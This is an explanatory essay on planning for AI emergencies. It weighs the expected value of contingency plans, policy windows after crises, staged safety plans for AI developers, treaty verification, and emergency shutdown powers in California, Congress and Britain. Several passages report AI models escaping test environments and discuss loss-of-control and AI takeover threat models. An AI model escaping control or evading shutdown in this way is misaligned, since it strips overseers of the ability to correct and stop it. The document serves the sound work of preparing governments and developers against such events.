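In the worked example on single decision-makers, studying a crisis beforehand was worth 2.4 to a company that then followed the resulting rule. Suppose a plan is worth 2.4 if the company adopts it and nothing otherwise. If the plan costs 1 to make, it is worth making only if the chance of adoption is above 1/2.4, or about 42%. If it costs 0.1, a chance of about 4% is enough. A sceptic who puts the chance at 20% should therefore make the plan if it costs 0.1 but not if it costs 1.

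False reassurance makes planning harder to justify. In the same example, software for tracing an escaped model was worth up to 4.2 to a company that would otherwise improvise. Suppose managers who know that a plan is sitting in a drawer become 10 percentage points less likely to pay for the software. If they never adopt the plan, it has done 0.42 of harm on top of what it cost to write. With *q* as the chance of adoption, *c* as the cost of the plan and *h* as the harm from an ignored plan, the plan is worth making when 2.4*q* is greater than *c* + *h*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to:

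*q* > (*c* + *h*)/(2.4 + *h*)

| Fall in the chance of buying the software | Harm if the plan is ignored | Chance of adoption needed if the plan costs 1 | Chance needed if it costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 42% | 4% |
| 10 points | 0.42 | 50% | 18% |
| 25 points | 1.05 | 59% | 33% |

A short plan takes little effort to write, but it loses most of that advantage when nobody has the power to carry it out, because it can still reassure people as much as a serious plan. Clarke's fantasy documents cause harm through this kind of reassurance.

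The cost should also include the value of whatever the planners would otherwise have done. If their salaries come to 0.1, but they could have spent the month persuading the board to let engineers shut down a model on a Friday night, and that was worth 0.5, the plan costs 0.6. It then needs at least a 25% chance of adoption to be worthwhile, even if it reassures nobody.

On the other hand, planners can often raise the chance of adoption. If spending another 0.3 on rehearsals with the chief executive raises it from 20% to 40%, the plan gains 0.48 in expected value. The plan may also benefit many people outside the company. If it would be worth 24 to the whole world, a charity could reasonably pay 1 for it at a 5% chance of adoption. But nobody can measure a chance like that, and someone who has spent a year on a plan will probably overestimate it. This matters because when the benefit is huge,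 even a small made-up probability can make almost any plan look worthwhile.

### When a crisis makes a shelved plan wanted

The chance of adoption can also rise suddenly. The American political scientist John Kingdon explained how in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Officials notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and the political mood shifts, all largely independently. When a pressing problem, a workable proposal and a favourable mood coincide, a *policy window* opens. It may close within months, so proposals that specialists have already worked out have the best chance.

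In early 2001, for example, a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman recommended a new American agency for homeland security. The government did little about it until the attacks of 11 September. President George W. Bush resisted creating a new department, but then proposed one in June 2002, and Congress approved it that November. Adopting the idea doesn't show that it was good. The new department absorbed FEMA, and critics later blamed FEMA's loss of independence for some of the failures in the response to Hurricane Katrina.

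A disaster and a finished proposal are sometimes not enough to change policy. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Newtown, Connecticut. Polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported wider background checks on gun buyers, and senators from both parties had a bill ready by April. The shooting had changed the public mood, but opponents could still block the bill, which won 54 votes and needed 60.

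Crises may have a similarly mixed effect on AI policy. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid international progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. They point out that the Chernobyl disaster led to nuclear safety agreements and the 2008 financial crisis to new banking rules. But they accept that crises have not reliably produced good governance, and they find that responses work best when they build on existing institutions and expertise. Their three case studies are all of famous crises, so the paper can't show how often a crisis passes without any reform.

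Some people in AI policy want every organisation in the field to prepare for a "February 2020" moment, when AI suddenly becomes the most important political issue in the world. They argue that officials will have no time to think and will use whatever their advisers already know. In 2008, for example, Ben Bernanke, then head of the US central bank, used his academic research on the Great Depression. They therefore recommend that each organisation keep a checklist of specific tasks for the one to three crises it thinks most likely, update it twice a year, and use it to identify what the organisation lacks, such as a contact on the staff of the right congressional committee.

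Some groups reportedly found this kind of planning very helpful after the Hugging Face break-in, but these informal accounts don't show that they achieved more than others. Having a checklist ready also carries a danger, because an organisation that declares the emergency too early could lose its credibility and make officials less willing to listen to everyone else.

A plan that officials adopt only in the middle of a crisis is worth less, because some of its measures take months to prepare. Suppose there is a 5% chance that officials adopt the plan early, when it is worth 2.4. If they don't, there is a 40% chance that they adopt it during a crisis, when it is worth only 1.2. The plan's expected value is then 0.05 × 2.4 + 0.95 × 0.4 × 1.2, or about 0.58, so it is worth making if it costs 0.1 but not if it costs 1.

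If a window opens, other people will have proposals ready too. Curi reported that AI executives already hope to shape the laws that follow a catastrophe. Members of Congress have proposed a pause in advanced AI development, a ban on superintelligence and a compulsory "kill switch" for advanced systems. A group that decides not to write a plan because it expects nobody to adopt one may leave officials to choose among plans the group likes much less.

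### Plans for more or less cooperation

A plan that depends on a treaty is no help to a company whose government won't sign one. In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, outlined four plans for different levels of political will. Plan A assumes enough support for a strong international agreement to slow AI development. In Plan B, there is no such agreement, but the US government helps American companies gain time to work on safety. Plan C relies on a leading company that is willing to use up its lead on safety. In Plan D, even the company is mostly unwilling, so a small group of its employees does what it can.

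Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) is a plan for an imaginary developer called Magma, whose only aim is to stop AI systems, or people using them, from seizing power. Clymer recommends that Magma advance almost as quickly as it can until AI makes research on AI software about three times faster. During that time, Magma should spend most of its safety budget preparing for later dangers by warning people about them, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and developing extremely strong security.

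After that point, Magma's choice depends on its rivals:

- If the developers could plausibly agree on a long pause, Magma should always choose that.
- If they can't, and Magma isn't about to fall far behind, it should work towards handing its research over to AI systems that are at least as trustworthy as its staff.
- If it is about to fall far behind, it should drop out of the race and spend much more on safety research and advocacy. Clymer calls this "self-destruction".

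Clymer holds the last two recommendations only weakly.

Greenblatt's Plan D requires little more of an unwilling company than letting a few employees work on safety. Clymer's plan requires nothing of unwilling rivals, though Magma would share its safety research to make caution easier for them and try to agree with them on triggers for a slowdown. Plans C and D can go ahead without much help from government, but Clymer thinks Magma would need government agencies to test its defences and can't leave this until the last minute.

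Magma itself has to be extraordinarily willing to follow the plan. It must race for years and then be ready to give up its place in the race when it is losing. Its investors and staff would find that hardest to accept at that point. Clymer calls the plan a playbook and does not mean it to be enforceable. A real company could follow the advice to race and never act on the rest.

Dropping out might also achieve little. One reader who replied to Clymer's essay guessed that there was perhaps a 15% chance that the other major players would listen if the leading developer shut down and explained why. The reader expected them to ignore a developer that was behind. Clymer argues that a company in that position will soon lose its influence anyway, so it should use what it has left.

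Planning for several levels of cooperation makes it more likely that at least one plan will be usable. But a fallback can weaken the more ambitious plan, since a government that knows the companies are preparing to cope alone has an excuse not to negotiate. Planners can reduce this problem by stating how much more dangerous they think the fallback is.

### Work that needs nobody's consent

Some preparation doesn't depend on persuading anyone. An AI company's safety team can train its own members, civil servants can draft an emergency power before any minister wants it, and a laboratory can build tools for verifying a treaty that nobody has signed. Each of these may be worth much less than a full plan. But if effort and benefit are measured in the same units, a piece of work that takes 0.1 units of effort and has a 90% chance of bringing a benefit of 0.3 gains 0.17 on average, while a plan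 that takes 1 unit and has a 20% chance of bringing 2.4 loses 0.52.

Drafts can remain useful for a long time. In 1939 the British government had a War Book for moving the country onto a war footing. Mason, in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, writes that it could not have been designed or carried out without existing emergency powers and a series of War Books going back to 1911. In a peacetime example from Chatham House, an American-led draft to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration, was ready years before countries agreed to the Kigali Amendment in 2016. It took no sudden disaster for them to agree, but the draft could not be used until governments wanted it.

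Verification is harder, and people disagree about what to build first. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends that a US national laboratory start work on it early. Inspectors can measure how far a nuclear plant has enriched its uranium, but computers leave no such physical trace of what they have calculated. She therefore wants the laboratory to develop both older methods, such as inspections and remote sensing, and chips that enforce an agreement's limits themselves. She cites an estimate that convincing prototypes of one such chip design would take about 18 months of concentrated work.

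A September 2026 proposal modelled on the Cuban Missile Crisis puts the work in a different order. In its scenario, a president suddenly becomes alarmed about superintelligence and calls the heads of the AI companies to the White House. Officials would have no time to negotiate a detailed treaty or wait for new chips, so they would arrange an interim deal with China and check it with spies, satellites, inspectors and export records. The proposal therefore recommends that researchers first prepare methods officials could use and trust straight away, such as counting chips, monitoring data centres' heat and agreeing how inspections would work. It also recommends studying how to bargain with China and what the United States would do if the talks failed.

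On this view, chip-based enforcement can mostly wait, because a lot of money and talent would arrive once a deal had provided some time. Fewer than 100 people now work seriously on monitoring and verifying frontier AI, and according to the proposal, that number could grow a hundredfold or more.

The disagreement is about whether money can make up for a late start. It can if the chips take a long time mainly because few people are working on them. It helps less if the delay comes from testing a design, manufacturing it and replacing the chips already in data centres. The interim deal might also collapse before the chips are ready. In the two-developer game, the two sides had to catch almost all cheating when the prize for it was very large, which would be hard with spies and satellites. It therefore makes sense to put most people on tools for the interim deal, while keeping a small team on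 the parts of chip design that money can't speed up.

### What experts want governments to prepare

Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that officials often see trouble coming but don't plan for the worst forms it could take. They expect some ideas that look infeasible today to seem obvious and urgent later. The research organisation RAND says participants in its "Day After AGI" exercises play senior US national security officials who meet and must recommend a response to an AI crisis.

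Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear threshold for when an AI system's escape from human control should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control, and that developers write procedures for raising the alarm and practise them regularly. It also recommends that governments consider requiring developers to report incidents. Gruetzemacher (2026) points out that very little work deals with what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control.

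Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that "loss of control" appears in a California law, a US Senate bill and a European code of practice, but that policymakers have no shared, practical understanding of the term. Without one, officials could spend the first hours of a crisis arguing about whether it counts as loss of control.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants detailed plans for five crises that could arise if the US government took over the development of AGI:

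- The project pauses because its AI has become too dangerous.
- A nuclear-armed rival threatens to attack before the project succeeds.
- China builds AGI first, or is about to.
- A foreign state steals the model's weights.
- People inside the project use the AI to seize power.

For the first, she recommends that the United States tell China about the pause, ideally show it evidence of the danger, and start working towards a treaty. For the other four, she says little about what the plans should contain, but she wants them to be about as detailed as the SIOP, the American plan for nuclear war. The SIOP is an awkward model because its first version was rigid.

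She also suggests an emergency channel based on CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar channel would have helped the chief executive in the Friday case, who didn't know which official would understand her report on a Saturday. Unlike the five plans, this channel could be useful even if private companies continue to build the most advanced AI.

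Chatham House recommends "off-the-shelf" international agreements, with the main obligations and wording settled in advance. Governments could combine separate parts of these agreements to suit the crisis and use existing bodies to enforce them. Chatham House also wants emergency powers that take effect automatically when pre-defined triggers occur, with limits set by the courts. The paper suggests leaving the hardest questions, such as enforcement and limits on sovereignty, until governments approve an agreement. This makes drafting easier, but those questions are the most likely to block the agreement in a crisis. Chatham House accepts that governments will still need the political will to use a draft when the crisis comes.

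### What governments have adopted

By early December 2026, governments had done more to find out about AI risks than to prepare for an emergency. California already requires developers to report serious safety incidents. It has also passed laws to set up a register of AI auditors and a framework for independent organisations that check AI systems. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit AI systems that design their own successors. It also recommended requiring companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models.

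These recommendations are not yet law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The announcement followed dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments, and specialists in technology policy helped develop the proposals. This fits Kingdon's account, but the policy window could still close before the legislature votes.

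Members of Congress published an outline of the SAFE AI Act the day after California's announcement. The Act would let the federal government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises both proposals for relying on judgement without specifying what evidence would justify a shutdown. It also warns that a shutdown order is of little use if nobody has tested how to carry it out, and the untested power could give false reassurance.

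Britain has rejected a similar power. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, warned that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). TIME reports that the think tank wanted officials to be able to demand information from companies and restrict public access to their models. A year later, members of the House of Lords called for an emergency "kill switch" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). The government refused, and the Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*).

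The government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a good argument about models that anyone can download or that run on foreign servers. It is weaker for a model that runs only in a British data centre, and would be weaker still if California made it, because several frontier developers are based there.

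In October, the British government sought a different power, which could be useful before an emergency. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that ministers proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The government has also done some of its own planning. Its science office published five scenarios for AI up to 2030 so that officials could test policies against them (Global Government Forum, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*).

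*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that TC260, a Chinese standards body, added the principle "prevent loss of control" to its AI safety framework in 2025. The idea therefore has some official support, but the principle doesn't specify what to do when control is lost.

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | Law in California |
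| Independent checks on AI systems | California has passed laws to set up the framework |
| Power to inspect and test AI companies | Before Parliament in Britain |
| Emergency power to shut down a model | Recommended in California, outlined in Congress, rejected in Britain |
| Agreed threshold for a loss-of-control emergency | No government appears to have one |
| Off-the-shelf international agreement for an AI crisis | No government appears to have adopted one |
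| Plans for Hastings-Woodhouse's five crises | No public sign of adoption, and the project they assume does not exist |

Governments may have secret plans, so the last three rows of the table could be too pessimistic. The table also doesn't show that experts' proposals caused the laws that passed.

American officials have a severity scale for cyberattacks. Matthews's *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* describes six levels, from an insignificant incident to an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. The scale is part of a December 2024 draft update to a 2016 response plan. California's officials could draft a similar scale for AI before January, with observable signs for each level, such as whether a model has reached outside computers and whether its developer can still switch it off. They would need the legislature's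 consent only to give the scale legal force.
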